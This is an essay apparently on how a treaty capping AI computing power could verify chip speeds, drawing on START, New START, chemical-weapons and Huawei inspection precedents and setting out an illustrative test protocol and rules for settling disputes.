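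Escorts can confirm in seconds that a visitor's tape measure has no hidden functions. They could not confirm this for a laptop in an afternoon, because it contains billions of transistors and millions of lines of software. Instead of computers, visitors to a chip test would do better to bring devices simple enough for the escorts to take apart.

The annex also has a good model for checking host-supplied equipment that visitors don't trust. Inspectors at a missile base used the host's satellite receivers to confirm that a silo was the one they had picked. Before leaving for the base, they could test two receivers at two points with known coordinates, one point chosen by each side. A reading had to be within 12 seconds of arc of the known latitude and longitude, about 370 metres from north to south. The inspectors then sealed the receivers in a case and checked the seal at the silo. Inspectors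 could test and seal a host's clock in the same way, using a known time signal instead of coordinates.

The rules for neutron detectors were stricter. The host used a detector to show that an object on the front of a missile, such as a decoy, was not a nuclear warhead. It had to use the visitors' detector unless the joint commission had agreed that it could supply its own. It then had to give the other side an example of each device, with documents explaining how it worked, and the other side had 30 days to accept or refuse it. Inspectors could partly dismantle the sets that the host then delivered, lock them away under their own seals and choose which one to use at the next inspection.

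### Covers over the warheads

START and New START both required inspectors to count the warheads on a few missiles every year. Both governments kept the shape of their warheads secret, so the host could cover them before the inspectors came in. Under New START, inspectors could measure hard covers, which have a fixed shape, beforehand, but could only look at soft ones. Each inspector then had up to 15 minutes to count the covered objects from no more than five metres away.

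The covers were not supposed to interfere with counting warheads, but both sides' covers caused problems. Under START, American inspectors complained that some Russian covers were too large for them to tell how many warheads were underneath. The US Navy put a single hard cover over the whole front of a missile, and the other side had doubts about the Trident II, a submarine missile that counted as eight warheads.

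The Navy held a demonstration at its base in Kings Bay, Georgia, in February 2005. The U.S. Government's *Coordinated Plenary Statement on Reentry Vehicle Inspections of Trident II SLBMs* (2005) added a step to every later inspection of the missile. While two pairs of inspectors watched, base staff measured the distance from the top of the cover to the top of the third-stage motor. The result had to be within 3 centimetres of the distance measured at the demonstration, which was 23 or 24 centimetres depending on the configuration. If it was, the inspectors put an asterisk in the report in place of the number of warheads, and a note explained that they had "indirectly confirmed" that there were no more than eight.

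Russia's single-warhead SS-25 needed a more elaborate solution, which the U.S. Government's *JCIC Coordinated Plenary Statement on Reentry Vehicle Inspections of SS-25 ICBMs* (2007) describes. At a demonstration in 2006, the two sides recorded four dimensions of the cover, and later covers had to match them to within 5 percent. At each inspection, the escorts threaded a wire cable through every part of the cover's rear frame so nobody could take the frame apart, and the inspectors sealed the cable's ends. The escorts also tied a cord around one of the frame's spokes and left the ends hanging out. The inspectors put two more seals on the cord and could see them during the 15 minutes of viewing, so they knew the frame was the one they had examined.

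The two sides settled the Trident II dispute almost eleven years after START entered into force, and the SS-25 dispute after more than twelve. Other disputes were still open when the treaty expired. In 2010 the American official Rose Gottemoeller said the two sides had dropped these disputes, according to The Moscow Times' *US Says START Spats Didn't Include Cheating*. The State Department nevertheless judged that Russia had kept to the treaty's central limits.

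A host could cover a chip more easily than a warhead, for example by bolting a metal plate over the circuit board with a window for the serial number. But visitors would want proof that the plate was not hiding a second chip or a switch. The missile powers took a decade to resolve a similar doubt about warheads.

### Managed access under the Chemical Weapons Convention

The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, lets a member demand a challenge inspection almost anywhere in another member's territory. To make this tolerable, the convention gives the host a right to "managed access", which lets it remove papers from offices, cover equipment, log off computers and have inspectors choose rooms at random instead of seeing them all. The host may also limit sample analysis to checking for the chemicals on the treaty's lists and their breakdown products, so that the results do not reveal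 the recipe for a legal product. In return, the host must make every reasonable effort to show that what it hides is unrelated to chemical weapons.

As of 2025, no member of the Chemical Weapons Convention had requested a challenge inspection, so the full procedure had been tested only in mock inspections. American law also weakens the procedure by letting the president refuse an inspection on national security grounds and by forbidding inspectors to send samples to laboratories abroad.

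Before the US Senate approved the Chemical Weapons Convention, Kathleen Bailey of the Lawrence Livermore laboratory testified about an experiment in which analysts tested soil and water from around rocket propellant factories. They were able to learn classified details of the propellant and how it was made. The convention addresses this risk by limiting what the testing instrument reports, and a chip test could likewise limit the timing data it reports.

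### Information barriers in warhead trials

A radiation detector can confirm that an object contains plutonium, but a detailed reading can also reveal how a weapon is built. In July 1989 American scientists put a sensitive detector next to a warhead on the Soviet cruiser *Slava* in the Black Sea, and they later published the spectrum, which showed the isotopes inside. Governments that wanted regular measurements needed a device that would not reveal the spectrum.

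In August 2000, the Los Alamos laboratory showed Russian officials a system that measured a plutonium weapon component in a closed container and answered six yes-or-no questions with coloured lights. The questions included whether plutonium was present, whether it was weapons-grade and whether there was more than an agreed amount. If anyone opened the enclosure, a watchdog circuit cut off the power.

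The barrier protected the design well enough for both governments to attend the demonstration, but it made the device hard for both sides to trust. The visitors cannot be sure that the green light on a device built by the host reflects a real measurement, and the host cannot be sure that a device built by the visitors does not store the spectrum. Russia, the United States and the International Atomic Energy Agency worked on such devices together from 1996, but the programme ended in 2002 before the agency had checked any warhead material with them.

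Britain and Norway later designed an information barrier together and held a trial inspection in Norway in 2009, using radioactive cobalt in place of plutonium. Joint design helps, as does building several copies so that the visitors can take one home and examine it, but someone still has to trust the processor inside. Moritz Kütt and Alexander Glaser of Princeton University built a prototype around the 6502, the processor used in the Apple II and other early home computers. The 6502 is simple enough to check, and its designers had no reason in 1975 to plant a back door for deceiving warhead inspectors.

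### The Huawei centre in Banbury

Huawei opened an evaluation centre in Banbury, England, in 2010 to persuade the British government that its telephone equipment was safe. Engineers there searched Huawei's source code for flaws. Huawei owned the centre and employed the engineers, who held British security clearances. The code stayed on Huawei's premises. In 2013 a parliamentary committee objected that Huawei was in effect policing itself. The government then created an oversight board, chaired by a senior official of GCHQ, the British signals intelligence agency.

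The arrangement kept the code out of competitors' hands, and in its published reports the board complained of bad engineering, not leaks. By 2018 the board could offer only limited assurance about the equipment, because Huawei's process for turning source code into finished software was so untidy that the engineers could not show that the code they had read was the code running in the phone networks. In one product they found 70 complete copies of four different versions of a common encryption library. The board blamed these problems on poor practice rather than interference by the Chinese state.

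In July 2020 the British government ordered phone companies to remove Huawei's equipment from their 5G networks by the end of 2027. Its reason was that new US sanctions would force Huawei to change its chip suppliers, so the security agency could no longer vouch for future products.

Two lessons carry over to chips. First, reading a program is of little use unless the inspectors can also show that the chip is running it. Second, a chip maker would worry about an oversight board chaired by an intelligence official, because the official's agency could use any flaw the engineers find to break into the chips.

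### A protected test, step by step

An illustrative protocol could combine these methods. The host would operate the machine, and the visitors would control the inputs and the clock.

1. Before the visit, the two governments agree on the test programs and on every figure that may leave the room. Both sides can read the programs' source code.
2. The visitors fill tables with random numbers, encrypt them and bring them on write-once discs. The tables for an 8-bit multiplication of the size used earlier take up about 92 megabytes, so seven pairs fit on one CD.
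3. The visitors bring two identical timers built from old, simple electronics. The host chooses one for use and takes the other apart, as in the 1990 protocol on nuclear tests.
4. The host installs the chips that the referees have drawn and covers the circuit boards, leaving only the serial numbers visible. The visitors wait in the next room.
5. The host compiles the program with its own compiler. The referees record the fingerprint of the compiled file and lock a copy in a safe at the site, under both sides' seals.
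6. The visitors draw lots for the sizes and order of the jobs. For each job the timer releases the key to the encrypted tables and starts counting. It stops when the host's machine returns the fingerprint of the finished answer.
7. A second simple device checks the answer, and a power meter records the average for the whole job.
8. For each chip and program, the equipment prints the speed to the nearest percent, whether the answers were correct, and the average power. The host erases everything else and keeps the discs.

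With 25 chips and four programs, the visitors would leave with 300 entries. A longer session that logged every chip's clock speed, temperature and power could produce gigabytes of data.

The meter must show only average power because a chip's power draw changes with each operation. Someone who recorded it thousands of times a second could learn how the chip schedules its work.

The device that checks the answers can be slow, thanks to a method that the Latvian mathematician Rūsiņš Freivalds published in 1977. Suppose the chip has multiplied tables A and B and reported the result C. The device makes up a single column of random zeros and ones, r, and tests whether

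A × (B × r) = C × r

If C is correct, the two sides always match. If it is wrong, they differ at least half the time, so checking 20 different columns would miss an error less than once in a million. For tables of 7,168 by 8,192 and 8,192 by 4,096, the full multiplication takes about 240 billion multiply-accumulate steps, while one check takes about 122 million, about 2,000 times fewer. The two sides can be compared exactly for whole numbers. For the rounded numbers used in most training, the parties would have to agree on how large a difference to allow.

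An exact answer also reveals nothing about the chip, because every chip that multiplies correctly gets the same one. The check would expose a machine that used shorter numbers than the declaration sheet states.

### How a host could falsify the run

The host cannot start before the timer releases the key, and it cannot produce the fingerprint before the work is done. A printed speed of 800 trillion operations a second therefore proves that the machine under the cover is at least that fast. But the host benefits from a low figure if computing power is capped. It could lower the clock speed, leave the arithmetic units idle part of the time, return the fingerprint late or put a slower chip under the cover.

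The secrecy rules make all of this easier, because visitors in the next room cannot log the clock speed, read the firmware or hear how fast the fans are running. Several checks would still work.

A late answer is the easiest to catch. If the host adds the same delay to every job, the visitors can remove it by comparing two jobs with different amounts of work, W<sub>1</sub> and W<sub>2</sub>, which take times t<sub>1</sub> and t<sub>2</sub>:

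speed = (W<sub>2</sub> − W<sub>1</sub>) ÷ (t<sub>2</sub> − t<sub>1</sub>)

Suppose a chip takes 80 seconds to do 60,000 trillion operations and 155 seconds to do twice as many. The extra 60,000 trillion operations took 75 seconds, so the chip does 800 trillion a second and the delay is 5 seconds. Timing only the shorter job would have given 750 trillion a second. Comparing the two jobs does not reveal the chip's true speed if the host slows the chip in proportion to the work.

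Seals and serial numbers would make it hard to swap in a slower chip. The average power draw would reveal idle circuits unless the host kept them busy with pointless work. The referees could use the locked copy of the program to rerun the test if a dispute arose. Anything the host had hidden during the session would not affect later checks on chips in data centres or chips bought on the open market.

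Choosing the size of each job by lot is meant to stop firmware from recognising the test. But a visitor who could choose sizes freely would learn how big the chip's internal memories are, as the Citadel researchers did with Nvidia's. The parties would have to limit the number of jobs, and the equipment could be set to report only the average speed and whether any job was unusually slow.

The best remedy is probably to put the burden of proof on the host. During START base inspections, escorts had to satisfy the inspectors about any covered object large enough to matter. A host showing chips could likewise hide whatever it wanted, but under the agreement inspectors would assume the worst about the hidden part. They could measure the outline of the dies through an opening in the cover, and if the host would not show how many arithmetic units the dies contained, they would estimate the chip's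 rating from its area. For an Ascend 950, that estimate would be about four times the declared figure, so Huawei would have a strong reason to show the units.

### Whether the leakage would defeat the session

Leakage may be manageable, partly because rivals can already study these chips. Nvidia sells Rubin in large numbers and TechInsights has published what is inside the Ascend 910C, so visitors would learn little more from ten days with the same chips. What they did learn would soon be out of date, because Nvidia and Huawei both plan new accelerators about every year, and a rival needs longer than that to turn a circuit idea into its own product. The United States and Russia found a way to count warheads under covers, even though the shape of a warhead can stay secret and useful for decades.

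The opposite case rests on what people could learn about the software. START's inspectors could take home little more than a few measurements, but a compiler engineer who has spent ten weeks making programs run well on a foreign chip will remember how its software works, and escorts cannot prevent that. The visitors' government could also use the session to look for suppliers to sanction or flaws to exploit. A host that feared this would insist on so many covers, sealed rooms and rounded figures that the visitors could not tell a slow chip from one that had been deliberately slowed. The visitors would then distrust the result, even though the host had let them into its laboratory.

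Small programs like those in the protocol reveal little, and the host's engineers can write them without letting visitors near the compiler. Reference workloads reveal much more, because visitors can trust the result only if they have tuned the software themselves. If a chip is on open sale, visitors can do most of that tuning at home on chips they have bought, subject to the export-control exemptions. If the owner never sells the chip, the parties could skip the reference workloads and rely on small programs and an upper limit based on a physical count of units. The owner would keep its secrets but get a less precise rating, probably a higher one.

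## Recording the result and settling disagreements

START inspectors wrote up an exhibition before they left the site. Under the inspection protocol (text from the Federation of American Scientists), the team leader normally had two hours from the start of the closing procedures to hand over an official report in the inspectors' own language, with an unofficial translation. The report listed the missiles, stages and launchers the team had seen and every signed measurement, and it included the photographs. Each side kept a copy of the signed report.

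The report had to be factual, so inspectors could write that a stage measured 8.08 metres but could not make accusations. The host could add written comments, and the two sides tried to clear up ambiguities before they signed. If one side thought the other had broken the rules of the visit, however, it could put a complaint in the report and the other could add a reply, according to the State Department's *START Treaty Inspection Protocol*. By signing, a government therefore accepted the readings as a record, even if it was not satisfied.

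The figures that mattered afterwards were in the treaty's data base, a long memorandum listing each side's missiles and launchers and their dimensions. Inspectors at bases used those dimensions to work out which containers they could search, so a wrong entry could mislead them for years. Correcting an entry took a formal agreement. The State Department's *Joint Compliance and Inspection Commission Agreement Number 1* and the agreement that follows it date from 23 October 1992, two years before START entered into force. In the second, the parties raised the listed number of Soviet mobile missiles in storage from 60 to 66 and lowered the number of American training launchers from 11 to 10. They also specified which variants of the SS-18 were 35.7 metres long in their canisters and which were 38.9, and replaced one Russian word for "any" with another.

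### The commissions

START's Joint Compliance and Inspection Commission made these corrections. It usually met in Geneva, and any party could call a session. The State Department's *Protocol on the Joint Compliance and Inspection Commission* also provided for special sessions on urgent doubts about compliance. The CFE treaty's Joint Consultative Group met twice a year, and any member could call an extra session, under the *Protocol on the Joint Consultative Group*.

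| Meeting | Reply due | Latest opening | Longest duration |
|---|---|---|---|
| START, ordinary session | 14 days after the request | 30 days after the proposed date | No limit |
| START, special session | 7 days after the request | 10 days after the proposed date | 30 days |
| CFE, extra session | None | 15 days after the request | Four weeks, unless the group extended it |

A government that asked for a special session could also propose a visit to the place it was worried about, but the other side could refuse. The US government's legal analysis, available from the Federation of American Scientists, found no precedent for such visits in recent agreements and compared them to inspections with a right of refusal.

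None of the commissions could overrule a government's objection. A START agreement entered into force only when every party had consented. After the Soviet Union broke up, Belarus, Kazakhstan, Russia and Ukraine were all parties, and some of them might miss a session. If some did, the United States and one other party could sign an agreement, and the rest had 30 days to accept or object. Silence normally counted as consent, and an objector had to attend the next session. Parties that had consented could observe the agreement temporarily while they waited for the others. In the CFE group, a single objection blocked a decision.

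New START had a similar body, the Bilateral Consultative Commission, which held its nineteenth session in October 2021, according to the Congressional Research Service. It had only two members, so either could block any action.

### Four submarine missiles

The Soviet Union had not been required to show the first stages of its submarine missiles separately, and the commission settled American doubts about them with an agreement that became an annex to the inspection protocol. Under that agreement, the State Department's *Procedures for Additional Confirmation of the Dimensions of First Stages of SLBMs*, Russia agreed to hold an additional exhibition for each of four types: the SS-N-8, SS-N-18, SS-N-20 and SS-N-23. Each would take place when Russia first scrapped a missile of that type, after at least 30 days' notice.

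The missile arrived in one piece, and Russia did not want inspectors to watch workers take it apart. The procedure let both sides have their way:

1. Inspectors measured the whole missile to confirm its type. If workers had already removed some parts, the inspectors could measure those too.
2. They looked over the room where the separation would happen, to make sure that it did not already contain another first stage.
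3. They waited outside and could watch every exit while workers cut the missile at the point where its first stage drops off in flight, using the missile's own explosive devices.
4. They then measured the stage and received photographs of it.

Inspectors never saw the cut, but they could be confident that the stage they were shown came from the missile they had just identified. A chip maker could use the same procedure to open a package out of sight, as long as visitors had recorded the serial number, searched the room and watched the doors.

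Both sides agreed on what would count as an answer, so the inspectors could easily settle the dispute by measuring the right object with a tape measure.

### Trident tubes and B-52 bombers

The longest dispute under New START was about what a conversion had to achieve. To meet the treaty's limits, the United States converted 56 Trident II launch tubes, four on each of 14 submarines, and 41 B-52H bombers, and stopped counting them. In February 2018, on the day the limits took effect, Russia's foreign ministry announced that it could not confirm that the converted tubes and bombers were incapable of nuclear use.

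Podvig (2018) explains the objection in *New START controversies*. As he understands it, the US Navy removed the gas generators that push a missile out of its tube and bolted the covers shut. A crew could reverse both changes. The United States replied that New START did not require conversions to be irreversible, and that Russia could check the tubes during its inspections for as long as the treaty lasted.

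The treaty text partly supported each side. A government had to convert a weapon so that the other party could "confirm the results". If the method was ambiguous, it had to give a demonstration, but the text did not require the demonstration to convince anyone. The Congressional Research Service points out that the other party also could not demand a different method. Podvig at first thought that Russia was probably right. He became less sure after a reader pointed him to the list of permitted methods, from which a government could choose any one. The list included filling part of a tube with concrete, but also removing launch equipment. He adds that the negotiators left the methods loose partly because Russia had complained about the cost of conversions under START.

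Russia also wanted to count four silos that the US Air Force used for training. The Air Force said they were replicas that could not launch a missile, and Podvig largely agreed. He noted that one of the bases had offered public tours of its training silo, so Russian inspectors could easily have seen it.

The United States reported 800 launchers and bombers in September 2017, exactly the limit. Counting the 56 tubes, 41 bombers and four silos would have raised the total to 901.

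Russia was still objecting in October 2018, when its foreign ministry called the alleged breach "unacceptable", according to the Jersey Evening Post's *Russia challenges US compliance with nuclear arms treaty* (2018). Three months later the US Congress received an unsigned letter in which Russia complained that it had been unable to verify the Trident conversions since 2015 (*Russia Claims US Violating Treaty Over 'Unverified' B-52 Bombers, Missiles* (2019)). The two governments had considered a joint statement that they agreed to disagree, but did not issue one. The dispute was still unresolved when they extended New START for five years in February 2021.

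Russia was right that the bomber conversions could be undone. After New START expired in 2026, the US Air Force said it was ready, if ordered, to restore nuclear capability to the 30 B-52Hs that could carry only conventional weapons, which would make all 76 nuclear-capable, according to The War Zone's *USAF Ready To Make All B-52s Nuclear-Capable*. This would not have broken the treaty, which was already over, but it shows that a reversible limit gives little assurance once the agreement behind it ends. An accelerator that its maker has slowed with a firmware setting has the same weakness.

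### How the inspections stopped

The American reply on the Trident tubes depended on inspections continuing, but they ended before the treaty did. By early 2020 the two sides had exchanged almost 20,000 notifications and held at least 15 exhibitions. In the treaty year that began that February, each side carried out two inspections before they agreed to pause inspections because of the coronavirus. The pause was supposed to last until May.

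Inspections never resumed. In August 2022, six months after its full-scale invasion of Ukraine, Russia refused to admit American inspectors, arguing that Western sanctions and flight bans kept its own inspectors from travelling on equal terms. In November it postponed a meeting of the commission, and on 31 January 2023 the United States declared Russia in breach, according to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *The New START Agreement*. NATO's members backed that finding three days later in the *Statement by the North Atlantic Council on the New START Treaty* (2023), and added that the United States was in compliance.

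Vladimir Putin announced the suspension on 21 February 2023. From 28 February Russia stopped sending all data and notifications, including those about conversions, according to the State Department (2025). A month later the Biden administration said it would withhold its own data in return, according to *US, Russia Stop Sharing Nuclear Forces Data* (Gordon, 2023). The American government still found no major breach of the treaty's limits that year, but it now relied on satellites and other intelligence.

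New START expired on 5 February 2026 after 15 years, almost six of them without inspections. The treaty's commission could not help because it had only two members and one had stopped attending. In September the Kremlin's spokesman said a replacement would need "very lengthy, meticulous, and expert-level negotiations" (*Kremlin Says US-Russia Arms Control Talks Should Have Started ‘Yesterday’*).

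### Rules for a disputed chip

Under START's launch-weight rule, a government could hold up a rival's new missile by not agreeing on how to weigh it, while under New START the owner of a converted launcher could ignore the other side's doubts. Either rule would reward stalling in a chip regime, so the regime would need a rating that applies automatically while the two governments argue.

The START treaty text published by the US State Department has two precedents for counting a weapon whose status is not yet settled. For most new missiles with several warheads, a formula based on throw-weight set a minimum warhead count. If a missile's front section had a fundamentally new design, the commission had to decide whether the formula applied. Until it did, the missile counted at the largest number of warheads it had carried in flight tests, and each side could have no more than two such types.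 A converted bomber stayed in its old category until the other side had inspected it or had let 20 days pass without an inspection.

An illustrative set of chip rules could build on these.

While a dispute runs, the chip's provisional rating is the highest speed that either side has measured with correct answers. This rule is safer for chips than it was for nuclear tests, where an instrument could err in either direction. A timed run can overstate a chip's speed for only a few reasons, such as lax accuracy rules, an unusually fast sample or a mistake in counting the work, and the parties can check for all of these on the sealed chips.

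The rule for a visiting team that fails to arrive on time could apply to every step of a dispute. If either side misses a deadline, the other side's figure would take effect. The side whose figure proves wrong could also pay for the repeat tests, which would discourage frivolous objections.

Owners should be able to install a new chip before the parties agree on its rating, because a popular model ships in the tens of thousands every month. An owner with room under its cap can keep installing the chips at the provisional rating. Waiting makes sense only for a chip so unusual that none of the agreed programs will run on it, and the parties could limit each side to a few of those, as START did.

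If a rating is based on sustained speed, the chip needs a retest when software updates raise that speed by some threshold, perhaps 10 percent. The parties would have to measure the gain from the last signed report, not from the previous release. Otherwise, four releases that each add 5 percent could make a chip 22 percent faster without triggering a retest.

A retest would change the rating of every chip already installed. Suppose a government owns 200,000 chips rated at half a reference chip each, which puts it at a cap of 100,000 reference chips. If new software makes its chips 25 percent faster, they count as 125,000, and the government has to switch off 40,000 of them or ask for more time. It would therefore have a strong reason to keep the software secret. A grace period of a year or so would weaken that incentive, but it would let the government exceed the cap in the meantime.

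If the unit is "one H100", an H100 always counts as one, and improvements to its software lower every other chip's rating. The parties could avoid this by defining the unit as a fixed speed on a fixed task. Nvidia's chips would then need retests like everyone else's.

The rules should also cover what happens if visits stop. Old ratings could stay in force, and the owner could send sealed samples of new chips to the neutral laboratory, which might still be possible during a pandemic or a flight ban. If the owner refused, its new chips would count at the estimate based on their die area.

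### Two speeds for one chip

Suppose the treaty defines one unit as a chip that trains an agreed model at 8,000 tokens a second, and each side may own 100,000 units. The host has 150,000 of its new accelerators and installs 10,000 more a month. At the joint test, the host's engineers train the model at 4,000 tokens a second, and the visitors reach 4,800 on the same chips. Each side's repeat runs agree within 1 percent. The visitors are faster because they do part of the arithmetic in 8 bits instead of 16, and the host says this makes the model less accurate than the rules require.

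| | Host's figure | Visitors' figure |
|---|---|---|
| Tokens a second | 4,000 | 4,800 |
| Rating in units | 0.5 | 0.6 |
| Host's 150,000 chips count as | 75,000 | 90,000 |
| More chips the host may install | 50,000 | about 16,700 |

Both team leaders sign a report with both figures, and the host adds its comment about accuracy, so neither side has to concede anything. But the two sides disagree about whether the visitors' answers were good enough, so the rule about correct answers does not yet decide the provisional rating, and the parties would need a further default. In this example, the visitors' figure applies if their model passes a quick accuracy check that both sides agreed on before the session. The model narrowly passes. The host replies that the quick check is too lenient and asks for the full one.

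The host requests a special session under START's deadlines and proposes to open it in ten days. The visitors must answer within seven days and can delay the opening by ten more days, to day 20. The session can last 30 days, so it ends by day 50. At 10,000 chips a month, the host would reach its cap on about the same day, so it has a strong reason to send its sealed chips to the neutral laboratory at once.

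The laboratory runs both programs and applies the full accuracy test. If the visitors' model passes, the rating stays at 0.6 and the host must stop installing chips or retire older ones. If it fails, the laboratory discards the visitors' figure but does not automatically adopt the host's. It also runs the visitors' program entirely in 16 bits and gets 4,300 tokens a second, because their engineers had found a better way to schedule the work. The rating becomes 0.54, and the host, which now has about 166,700 chips, may install roughly 19,400 more.

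The two governments might still disagree about whether the accuracy test itself is fair. They could argue about that in the joint commission for years, as they did over the Trident tubes. Meanwhile, the laboratory's figure would stand, and neither side could change it by refusing to meet.
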